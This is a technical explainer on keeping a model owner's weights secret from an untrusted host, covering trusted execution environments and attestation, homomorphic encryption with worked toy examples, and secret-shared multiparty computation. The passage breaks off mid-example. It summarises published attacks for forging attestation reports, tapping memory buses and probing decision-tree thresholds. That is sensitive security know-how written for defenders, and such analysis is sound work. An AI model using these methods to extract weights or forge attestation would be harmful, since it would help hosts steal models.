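1. On its own premises, the bank encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service that the host does not control.
2. The host stores the encrypted file and starts an isolated virtual machine with the bank's software in it.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software, called a measurement, and signs it.
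4. The bank's key service checks the signed measurement. If it is right, the service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine's protected memory.
6. It sends them over an encrypted link to a GPU in confidential mode, which computes the predictions.

This changes the three stages at which ordinary hosting exposes the weights:

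| Stage | Ordinary hosting | With a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Loading into main memory | Readable | Encrypted with a key inside the processor |
| Transfer to the GPU | Readable | Encrypted with a key that only the two ends have |
| Multiplication in the GPU | Readable | Unencrypted, but hardware blocks the host's access |

A small classifier may not need a GPU. ResNet-20's 270,000 weights take up about a megabyte, which an ordinary processor can handle. The model's owner can stop at the fifth step and has one fewer chip to trust.

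### The isolated virtual machine

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that runs the clients' virtual machines, can read and change everything in those machines' memory. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the AMD design, which treats the hypervisor as an adversary.

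A small security processor on the AMD chip generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory chips. The controller encrypts data written to memory and decrypts data read back, so the weights are readable only inside the processor package, and an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext.

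Encryption alone would let the host tamper with the virtual machine, for example by swapping two encrypted pages of memory or restoring an old one. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the hardware checks this table when software uses the memory. Intel's TDX also combines encrypted memory with protection against tampering. Neither guarantees that the service will keep running, since the host can switch off the machine at any time.

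### Measurement and key release

Encrypted memory would be useless to the bank if the host had loaded a different program into it. The AMD security processor therefore measures the virtual machine while loading it. For each page of memory, it computes

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Here H is SHA-384, a hash function that turns any data into a 384-bit number, which changes unpredictably if even one bit of the data changes. Each measurement includes the one before, so the final value depends on every measured byte and on the loading order. If the host adds an instruction that writes the weights to disk, the final value will not match the expected one.

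The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, an initial set of files and the start-up settings. It does not cover files the machine opens later or code it downloads, so the bank must either put its prediction software among the initial files or have the measured software check everything else before using it.

Once the virtual machine is running, it requests the key from the bank's key service, which replies with a random number that it will accept only once. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair and requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings and a 64-byte field where the virtual machine puts a hash of the random number and its public key. The security processor then signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD burned into the chip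 during manufacture.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the key service. A chain of certificates must connect the report's signature to the chip maker, the measurement must match an approved version, and the random number must be the one just issued, which stops the host from reusing an old report. The service should also reject outdated firmware and any virtual machine that allows debugging. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weight key with the public key named in the report. The host relays this message but can't read it, because the private key is in protected memory.

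### The Weight Custody Manifest

Model owners currently have to write their own rules for releasing keys. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a proposed standard for such rules, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for owners whose customers insist on running the model on their own machines, which makes the customer the host. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements, and carries the signatures of the model's builder and of the custodian that runs the key service. The protected software must renew its permission to use the weights at set intervals, or stop serving the model and erase the key.

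The public demonstration tests only the logic of these rules. When Siddique ran it, the key service released the key for an approved measurement but not for a changed one. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the demonstration runs the key service and the model's software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no weights and uses no TEE. The standard's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

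OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. This would show that the procedure works on real hardware, but the secrecy of the weights would still depend on how well that hardware resists attack.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published little about the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of it from NVIDIA's patents and from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

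The GPU's protection depends on a virtual machine protected by a technology such as SEV-SNP or TDX. When the system starts, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The virtual machine, which holds the weights first, encrypts them with one of these keys and puts them in memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them.

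The GPU also has a secret key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip, and signs its own attestation report, so the owner has two reports to check. Intel offers a service that verifies the report from a TDX machine and forwards the GPU's evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA.

Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory at runtime. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe the weights as encrypted there, at least in the newer Blackwell generation, but they assumed the system was secure. If Gu and colleagues are right, the weights' secrecy at runtime depends on access controls and the chip's packaging. The memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU's processor, and probing it would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover such attempts.

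Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU can obtain the key, and the software on the main processor passes along data it cannot read. The secrecy of the weights would then not depend on the virtual machine's security. In NVIDIA's system, an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can read everything before it reaches the GPU.

### What the owner still has to trust

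With a TEE, the owner of the weights must trust the chip maker, among other things, instead of the host's staff and software. If the chip is AMD's, the owner must trust that AMD built it without a back door, kept its root keys safe and wrote sound firmware. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the owner must also trust a design that outsiders find hard to inspect. If the host makes its own security hardware, as Amazon does with Nitro, an attestation report gives little assurance to an owner who distrusts the host, because the host controls the hardware that signs it.

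The owner also has to trust the software inside the TEE. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. In Siddique's words, "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." A bank that approves a large software package without reading it might approve a debugging command that prints the weights. A small classifier's program, which multiplies a few tables of numbers, is much easier to audit than the software for serving a large language model.

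The signing keys matter just as much, because the key service has no direct access to the machine and relies on the signature alone. Someone who can forge signatures can obtain the weight key without a TEE. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

Someone could also forge an attestation report by breaking the signature scheme, so owners should ask which scheme their hardware uses. SEV-SNP uses ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve scheme that a large enough quantum computer could break. Newer, post-quantum schemes are designed to resist such computers. An owner can re-encrypt a weight file with a different algorithm, but has to wait for the chip maker to change how reports are signed.

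### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured how much a TEE slows down AI models, using one server with an Intel processor and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same GPUs, disks and model files, once with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode on and once with both off. They restarted the server between runs because leftover processes could distort the results. In one early run without these controls, a workload that actually lost 2% of its speed appeared to lose 16%.

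| Workload | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Large language model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Language model on one GPU, stock software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10 to 13% |

The GPU's calculations are hardly any slower. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication with the main processor. Every command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In a test with one popular serving program, each step of text generation involved about 185 commands, and the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. The program's output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Software that bundles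 the commands avoids nearly all of this delay.

Another program lost up to 39% because, in confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the program to copy each result back to main memory. Normally, the program copies one result while the GPU works on the next. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, the loss on one GPU was about 1% or less in most tests, but it was 6.5% in one setting with long inputs and outputs.

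Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that better software cannot remove. This explains why training takes longer, since the GPUs constantly exchange results. One training run with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. Loading a model is slower too. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 100 gigabytes of weights to a GPU takes about 29 seconds instead of 2, but this delay occurs only when the service starts.

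A classifier that runs on one GPU avoids the traffic between GPUs. If each batch of inputs requires 50 commands, the extra delay is about 0.6 milliseconds, or 6% of a 10-millisecond batch. Some designs shield only part of a model to save time, but most owners have little reason to do so when the delay is this small.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from low figures. (Asad also co-wrote the primer on SEV-SNP with two colleagues.) Their paired comparisons are careful, and they report the bad results along with the good. But the low figures depend on software changes that the standard versions did not yet include, so an owner who installs the usual packages should expect to lose a third of the speed at first. The study did not measure attestation and start-up time or test whether the protection keeps intruders out.

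### Forging reports with software alone

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the attestation of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without touching the hardware. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host's software and can replace firmware, as a malicious cloud provider could.

AMD had designed these chips to recover from security flaws. The chip derives its signing key by hashing a secret root value repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an attacker who breaks old firmware and gets its key cannot work out the key for a newer version. The owner can refuse reports from old firmware. But anyone who learns the root value can compute the key for every version, including future ones.

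Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that the chip prevented software from reading the root value but not from altering it. They could recover the whole value by making small alterations and observing whether the derived key changed. A host that did this could forge a report that the bank's approved software was running on the latest firmware, and the bank's key service would send the host the key.

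Shen and Qin reported this second step to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on a vulnerability that was already public. But a firmware update cannot make the root value secret again, so weights on such a chip remain at risk. The owner can still refuse to use Milan chips. AMD's certificates differ between processor families, so the key service can reject every report from that generation, including forged ones.

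Other recent attacks are easier to repair. Shen and Qin list several from 2025 and 2026 that undermine SEV-SNP by interfering with the chip's start-up or exploiting faults in its low-level code. AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for many of these, and the owner can require those versions before releasing a key. To stay protected, the owner has to keep these requirements up to date for as long as the service runs.

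### Attacks on the memory bus

A host can also attack the wires between the processor and the memory chips. Researchers published three such attacks in late 2025. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that costs less than 50 euros. The module redirects memory accesses while the machine is running, so it passes the start-up checks. According to KU Leuven, the attack extracted sensitive information from servers protected by AMD's SEV and by Intel's SGX, an older technology that shields individual programs.

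WireTap only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand and that the attack extracted the key an SGX machine uses for attestation. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the listening attack to the newer DDR5 memory, and to TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

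The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. This alone reveals little about a classifier's weights, which are mostly different numbers. But when a processor signs something, it repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and the pattern of repeats reveals the signing key. Intel's earlier encryption for personal computers lacked this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some of that protection to reach a terabyte.

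Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that passed every check. With that key, they could sign reports for unprotected software running on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. A dishonest host could therefore extract one server's key in a laboratory and forge reports to obtain the weights of any owner who accepts that server's signature, without touching the machine on which the owner believes the classifier is running.

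The chip makers do not intend to stop such attacks. AMD announces no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

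### When the attacker owns the building

Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the adversary is a remote hacker or administrator, who cannot fit a circuit board into a server, but much less sense if the adversary is the host, which has physical access to the servers.

Asad and colleagues describe this tension plainly. The company that operates the hypervisor is usually also the company that houses the machine. SEV-SNP distrusts the company in the first role and trusts it in the second. For the owner's purposes, the answer depends on who at the host is attacking:

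| Attacker at the host | Ordinary hosting | With a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator who copies memory | Gets the weights | Gets ciphertext |
| Operator who alters the software | Gets the weights | Gets no key, unless the chip has a flaw |
| Technician with an interposer | Gets the weights | Can get an attestation key and, with it, the weights |

Chuang and colleagues suggest two defences. The owner can require proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. Both defences work against an outsider who buys a server and pretends to be a cloud provider, but they do much less against the provider itself, because its technicians can reach the approved machines. The second defence also needs reports that identify the processor, but AMD lets cloud providers use an alternative signing key that hides which chip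 produced a report.

AMD has started to reduce the risk from some physical attacks. Its newer firmware checks at start-up whether a memory module is misreporting its size, as in the BadRAM attack, and the attestation report records whether the check was completed. An attack that starts redirecting memory accesses after start-up, as Battering RAM does, gets past this check. RAND's SL4 requirement that a TEE resist physical attack therefore goes beyond what AMD and Intel promise.

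A TEE still makes theft harder for the host as a company. Someone has to open a server, install equipment and use a forged report, rather than copy memory unnoticed. This leaves more traces and usually involves more people. The owner can make theft harder still by asking for locked cages, cameras and independent inspections. But these measures depend on people and contracts, which the owner hoped to replace with hardware.

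### Timing and access patterns

Even without breaking the encryption, the host can see when the virtual machine pauses, how long its operations take and which parts of memory it uses. AMD's threat model does not cover such leaks. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could also read the unencrypted addresses on the bus and reconstruct a program's memory accesses in detail.

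How much a classifier's timing and memory accesses reveal depends on the type of classifier. A neural network usually performs the same operations in the same order for every input. Its timing and memory accesses reveal the number and size of its layers, but little about the individual weights.

A decision tree is more exposed, because its path through memory depends on the input. Suppose a bank's tree first checks whether a payment exceeds some limit, then reads a different part of memory depending on the result. The host can open a customer account, submit different payments and watch which part the program reads. If the limit is a whole number of dollars up to 10,000, the host can find it with 14 payments by halving the range each time. Adding noise to the predictions would not help, since the host can ignore them. The owner can prevent this leak by having the program evaluate every branch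 of the tree for every input, in a fixed order, and then select the right result. For a small tree, the extra work is negligible.

Encrypted memory can also leak information if the host can read the ciphertext. Identical data at the same address produce identical ciphertext, so the host can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier state. Shen and Qin mention an attack, CipherSteal, that uses these patterns to steal the inputs of neural networks inside TEEs. It threatens the customers' secrets more than the model owner's. AMD's latest chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the key service can check that this feature is on. Chuang and colleagues bypassed this protection with their interposer, because the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus.

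GPUs can also leak information. *PAGE404* (2026) examined NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, when several clients share it. One client could identify another's type of workload with about 90% accuracy by measuring delays as the chip moved data between the processor and the GPU. It could also estimate the length of the text that a language model was processing to within about five tokens on average. The attack did not reveal the other client's weights, and an owner can keep other clients off the chip by renting all of it. The host can still make similar measurements, so NVIDIA's confidential mode disables some precise timers and profiling tools.

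*Kraken* (2026) studies how a GPU's electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it multiplies, and uses measurements taken close to the chip to infer the model's weights. It also includes an exploratory analysis of what leaks at a greater distance from large language models. Memory encryption does not prevent this kind of leak, because the GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them.

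## Homomorphic encryption: computing with weights the host cannot read

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. A host could therefore run a classifier whose weights stay encrypted even inside its chips, so probing the hardware would reveal only ciphertext.

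Most published systems for encrypted prediction encrypt the customer's input but leave the weights readable on the server, so they don't protect an owner who distrusts the host.

### Encrypted inputs and readable weights

*PRICE* (2026) is an image classification system in which a trusted device near the customer extracts features from a photograph, encrypts them and sends them to an "untrusted cloud". The cloud multiplies the encrypted features by weights it can read, so the design protects only the photograph. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026) likewise runs three small classifiers on encrypted images with unencrypted weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model on encrypted prompts and treats its weights as public.

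Some papers claim to keep the weights secret, but only from the customer. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) makes this claim for a setting where the server itself holds the trained weights. The diagram that introduces HE in *FHEON* can add to the confusion, because it shows a customer querying an encrypted model in the cloud, while the framework itself leaves the weights readable.

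| What is encrypted | Is the input hidden from the host? | Are the weights hidden from the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | Yes | No |
| Weights only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

An owner who distrusts the host needs one of the last two arrangements. The owner encrypts the weights on its own premises, under a key the host doesn't have, and uploads only the ciphertext. The host computes an encrypted score, and someone else decrypts it. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Outsourced Matrix Computation and Application to Neural Networks*, built what they believed was the first HE system to make predictions with both the model and the data encrypted.

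### An encrypted sum

Suppose a classifier has the weights (3, 1, 2) and a customer sends the readable input (1, 4, 2). The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 11. With a simplified version of modern HE, a host can compute this score without reading the weights.

The owner picks a secret key, *s* = 321. All arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so 10,005 becomes 5. To encrypt a number *m*, the owner picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and computes

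*c* = 100*m* + *e* − *a* · *s*

The ciphertext is the pair (*c*, *a*). Someone with the key decrypts it by computing *c* + *a* · *s*, which gives 100*m* + *e*, then dividing by 100 and rounding. The host receives only the last two columns of this table:

| Weight | Error *e* | *c* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6,645 | 4,217 |
| 1 | −1 | 5,407 | 8,052 |
| 2 | 3 | 8,747 | 1,936 |

The host multiplies the first pair by 1, the second by 4 and the third by 2, and adds them up:

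*c*: 6,645 + 4 × 5,407 + 2 × 8,747 = 45,767, which wraps around to 5,767

*a*: 4,217 + 4 × 8,052 + 2 × 1,936 = 40,297, which wraps around to 297

The pair (5,767, 297) encrypts 11. The owner computes 5,767 + 297 × 321 = 101,104, which wraps around to 1,104. Dividing by 100 gives 11.04, which rounds to 11.

The score must also stay encrypted, because a host that learned the scores for three different inputs could normally solve for all three weights.

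The small errors protect the key. Without them, a host that knew a single weight could usually find *s* by ordinary algebra. In this toy version, it could also try all 10,000 keys. Real schemes replace the single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. Their security rests on the ring learning with errors assumption, that no efficient algorithm can tell such ciphertexts from random data. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses settings for which the known attacks would take about 2^128 operations. In the guessing game for model secrecy, a host that sees only such ciphertexts has an advantage of practically zero.

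### Multiplying two encrypted numbers

In the example, the host can read the customer's input. If the customer encrypts it, the host has to multiply two ciphertexts. A network with several layers requires this even if the input is readable, because the first layer's results are encrypted and have to be multiplied by the second layer's encrypted weights.

Suppose the weight is 3 with an error of 2, and the input is 4 with an error of 1. Underneath the encryption, these are the numbers 302 and 401. Their product is 121,102, so the wrap-around point must be higher than before. Rescaling divides the product by 100 to restore the original scale, giving about 1,211, which stands for 12 with an error of 11.

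The errors of 2 and 1 have grown to 11, and the next multiplication increases the error further. If the host squares this result, it gets about 14,665 after rescaling, which decrypts to 147 instead of 144.

Multiplication also makes the ciphertext longer. The product of *c* + *a* · *s* and *c*′ + *a*′ · *s* contains a term with *s*², so the result has three parts instead of two. In a procedure called relinearisation, the host shortens it again with a helper key that contains an encryption of *s*². According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, multiplication and these follow-up steps often account for most of the computation.

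Designers choose much larger scales and wrap-around points, which leave room for a fixed number of multiplications in a row. Each multiplication uses up a "level". The small image classifier that Chen and colleagues built needs six levels, but a deep network would run out. Nobody knew how to continue past that point until 2009, when Craig Gentry solved the problem with bootstrapping. The host uses an encrypted copy of the secret key to carry out the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same number, with room for more multiplications, and the host never sees the number.

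Bootstrapping is slow compared with ordinary computer arithmetic. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.8 milliseconds for one refresh on an H100 GPU, and using eight GPUs only reduced this to 11.5. The delay is tolerable because a single ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, which the host refreshes together.

### Approximating everything else

Most homomorphic encryption schemes used for neural networks can only add and multiply, but the nonlinear functions between a network's layers often involve comparisons, divisions or exponentials. Jiang et al. and Chen et al. avoided these operations by training networks that square each number between layers.

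An existing network needs polynomials that approximate its usual functions. A polynomial can do this well only over a limited range, and Fan and colleagues give a bound on the required degree that grows in proportion to the width of that range. A few unusually large values inside the model therefore increase the computation needed for every value. An input that produces values outside the range could give a badly wrong answer, so Fan and colleagues add safety margins and checks.

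Even picking the category with the highest score is difficult under encryption. In both small image classifiers, the party that decrypts the result gets ten scores and finds the largest. If that party is the customer, it receives much more than a label, and exact scores make a model far easier to copy.

The host could instead pick the highest score under encryption. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without comparisons, called CutMax. It subtracts the average from each score, shrinks the differences, adds 1, and raises the results to a high odd power. With one of the paper's settings, the scores 1, 2 and 6 become roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 14.8 after one round. Three or four rounds usually make every score except the highest negligible. On outputs from language models, CutMax was 24 to 35 times faster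 than earlier methods.

### Encryption noise and privacy noise

HE and differential privacy both add random noise, but for different purposes. In differential privacy, the noise stays in the published result and protects the data, so stronger protection usually means a less accurate answer. In HE, the noise makes the key hard to find, and whoever has the key rounds it away. Some schemes leave a tiny error in the decrypted result, much like the rounding errors in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues' encrypted classifier labeled 98.4% of test images correctly, the same as without encryption.

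The limits on accuracy for noised weights don't apply here, because the host cannot read the predictions it computes.

HE also improves on the earlier scheme in which the bank subtracted its noise from the host's results. In that scheme, the bank had to multiply its noise by every customer's input, which takes as many multiplications as running the one-layer classifier itself. In the HE example, the owner needs only one multiplication, 297 × 321, no matter how many weights the classifier has.

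### Who decrypts the score

In systems that protect only the customer's input, the customer has the key. If the owner encrypted the weights under the same key, a customer who colluded with the host could get the encrypted weights and decrypt all of them. The host could also do this alone by opening a customer account.

If the owner keeps the key, customers encrypt their inputs with a matching public key, which cannot decrypt them. The owner decrypts each score and passes it on. The weights are then safe even if a customer and the host share what they have. But the owner sees every score, and could also read the inputs if the host gave it the ciphertexts. Jiang and colleagues instead give the key to a separate "authority", which both sides have to trust because it could decrypt both the model and the images.

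Multi-key encryption removes the need for such an authority. The owner encrypts the weights under its key, *s*₁, and the customer encrypts the input under its own key, *s*₂. After the host combines them, the ciphertext has three parts, (*c*, *a*₁, *a*₂), and decrypting it means computing

*c* + *a*₁ · *s*₁ + *a*₂ · *s*₂

The owner computes *a*₁ · *s*₁, adds fresh noise so that nobody can work out *s*₁ from the result, and sends it to the customer. The customer adds the other terms and reads the score. The owner never sees the score, and the customer's key cannot decrypt the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the host can therefore collude with either party without learning the other's secret. With the settings they used for their classifier, this extra protection increased the time for one multiplication from 59 milliseconds with one key to 165 with two.

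A threshold scheme uses a single public key and splits the secret key among several parties. For example, the key 321 could be split into 200 and 121. One party computes 297 × 200, the other computes 297 × 121, and the two results add to 297 × 321. As before, each party adds a little noise to hide its share. The participants have to agree on the key before any data is encrypted, whereas multi-key encryption lets new customers join with keys of their own. The owner must keep a share that is needed for every decryption, or the host and its customers could eventually collect enough shares to decrypt the weights.

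All of these designs require the owner, or someone it trusts, to take part in every prediction. This lets the owner reliably count queries and enforce limits, but it weakens the case for renting the host's machines. Jiang and colleagues' system took about 1.1 milliseconds per image to decrypt a result. Their unencrypted network needs only about 30,000 multiplications per image, which an ordinary processor could do in about 0.03 milliseconds. An owner who had to decrypt every answer would save time by running such a small classifier itself. A large model would change this comparison, but large models are also the slowest to run under encryption.

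### A host that sends the wrong ciphertext

Chen and colleagues assume that the host follows the protocol. A malicious host could send the owner the pair (6,645, 4,217) from the table of weights instead of the encrypted score. If the owner decrypted it and returned the result as usual, a customer working with the host would receive the first weight, 3.

The owner can't recognise a false request by looking at it, because every ciphertext resembles random data. Comparing the ciphertext with the uploaded file doesn't help much either, since the host can disguise an encrypted weight by adding another ciphertext whose contents it knows. Packing many weights into each ciphertext also makes the attack efficient. Chen and colleagues fit their classifier into fewer than twenty ciphertexts, so fewer than twenty false requests could reveal the whole model.

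*Cerium* (2025), a system for running HE on several GPUs, notes that HE by itself doesn't guarantee that the server has done the right computation. An owner facing a malicious host would need proof of this before decrypting anything. Such proofs exist but are slow even for unencrypted computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which proving one prediction by a network with 18 million weights took about a minute. Proving the corresponding encrypted computation would take longer.

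As a less demanding precaution, the owner can decrypt the scores itself and release only a label. The host can then learn only about one bit per request from a two-category classifier, for example by subtracting a known number from an encrypted weight and seeing whether the label changes. At 8 bits per weight, copying the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 this way would take about 2.2 million requests, which a query limit could prevent.

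### Current speeds

The fastest recent systems leave the weights readable:

| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Encrypted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (2018) | 64 handwritten digits | Laptop | 28.6 seconds | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | One handwritten digit | Laptop | 1.8 seconds | Yes |
| You and colleagues (2026) | One input to BERT-Base | Eight H100 GPUs | 4.9 seconds | No |
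| You and colleagues (2026) | 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds | No |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B | One H100 GPU | 366 seconds | No |

BERT-Base, an older language model that many companies have adapted into text classifiers, has about 110 million weights, while Llama-3-8B has eight billion. The times for Llama cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the model has to run again for every token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token on a GPU, so a 200-word answer would take about seven hours. The paper's stated concern is the privacy of users' data.

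Some recent classifiers are slow. The system in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) took 1.86 hours to classify one encrypted genetic sequence on a single GPU. It also left the weights unencrypted, and its design returns intermediate results to the customer.

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that HE was not yet mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference requires. The technique has improved quickly since then. You et al. ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system, THOR. A few seconds per input could be acceptable for a classifier that reviews insurance claims overnight, but not for one that approves card payments.

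The judgement still holds for large language models. You et al. took 94.5 seconds to process the encrypted Llama prompt on one H100. Without encryption, the same GPU can process it in roughly 10 milliseconds, nearly 10,000 times faster. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, also finds that cryptographic methods remain orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, and that most tests use models no larger than BERT.

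An owner who wants to hide the weights can't expect even these speeds. In Fan and colleagues' system, most of the large multiplications combine an encrypted number with an unencrypted weight. Encrypting the weights would make each of these a multiplication of two ciphertexts, which takes more computation.

Encrypted weights also take up far more memory. You and colleagues' software can store readable weights in a compact form and expand them when the GPU needs them, but it couldn't do this with encrypted ones. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an encrypted table of numbers was at least 14 times as large as the original. At that ratio, Llama-3-8B stored at three bytes per weight before encryption would take up about 340 gigabytes, more than four H100 GPUs can hold.

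The two systems with encrypted weights are much smaller. Jiang and colleagues' network has about 17,000 weights, and Chen and colleagues' has about 55,000. Both ran on ordinary laptops, so modern GPUs would probably be much faster. But Jiang and colleagues used weaker encryption, which the best known attacks could break in about 2^80 operations, and a host can keep the encrypted weights for years and wait for better attacks or faster computers.

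### What the host can still see

HE hides the numbers but not the program that uses them. The host has to know how many layers the network has, how large they are and in what order to run them. Cerium therefore treats the architecture as public, along with the size of the input and the number of tokens a language model generates. Fan and colleagues also treat the running time as public.

If the owner considers the architecture a trade secret, it could pad the layers with encrypted zeros to disguise their true sizes, but this would slow the computation further. A host that knows which polynomials replace the nonlinear functions can also estimate the range of values inside the model, because the owner fits the polynomials to that range.

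The running time reveals little about the weights themselves. The host's software can't choose its next step based on an encrypted number, so it performs the same operations whatever the weights are. Even with a decision tree, the host would have to evaluate every branch and combine the results without knowing which one applied.

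## Secure multiparty computation: splitting the weights between hosts

Homomorphic encryption requires somebody to guard a secret key and use it for every prediction. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can work without such a key. The owner splits each weight into random-looking parts, called shares, and gives each share to a different host. The hosts run the classifier together by exchanging messages, and the customer combines their results to get the answer. No host can read the weights unless it obtains the other hosts' shares.

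### A weight in two shares

Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 101, so 104 becomes 3. To split the weight 3, the owner draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and sends it to the first host. The second host gets 47, because 57 + 47 = 104.

The first host learns nothing about the weight from the 57. The weight would be 4 if the second host had 48, or 90 if it had 33, and the owner was equally likely to draw 57 whatever the weight was. The second host likewise learns nothing from the 47. In the guessing game for model secrecy, a host with one share has an advantage of exactly zero, however much computing power it has. Homomorphic encryption gives a weaker assurance, since someone may one day break the assumption behind it.

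The hosts can add shared numbers without communicating. If they split another weight, 1, into 80 and 22, the first host adds 57 + 80 and gets 36 after wrapping around, and the second adds 47 + 22 and gets 69. These two shares add up to 105, which wraps around to 4, the correct sum. The hosts can also multiply a shared number by a number they both know without communicating, because each host multiplies its own share.

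### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

If the customer's input is also secret, the hosts have to multiply two shared numbers. This is harder because the product includes terms such as the first host's share of the weight times the second host's share of the input. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*, all prepared in advance. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used software package that works this way.

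Take the weight 3, the input 4 and the triple (5, 7, 35):

| Number | First host's share | Second host's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 3 | 57 | 47 |
| Input, 4 | 90 | 15 |
| *a* = 5 | 60 | 46 |
| *b* = 7 | 20 | 88 |
| *c* = 35 | 81 | 55 |

1. Each host subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight, which gives −3 and 1. They exchange these results and add them, so both now know that the difference is −2.
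2. They do the same with the input and *b*. The results are 70 and −73, and the difference is −3.
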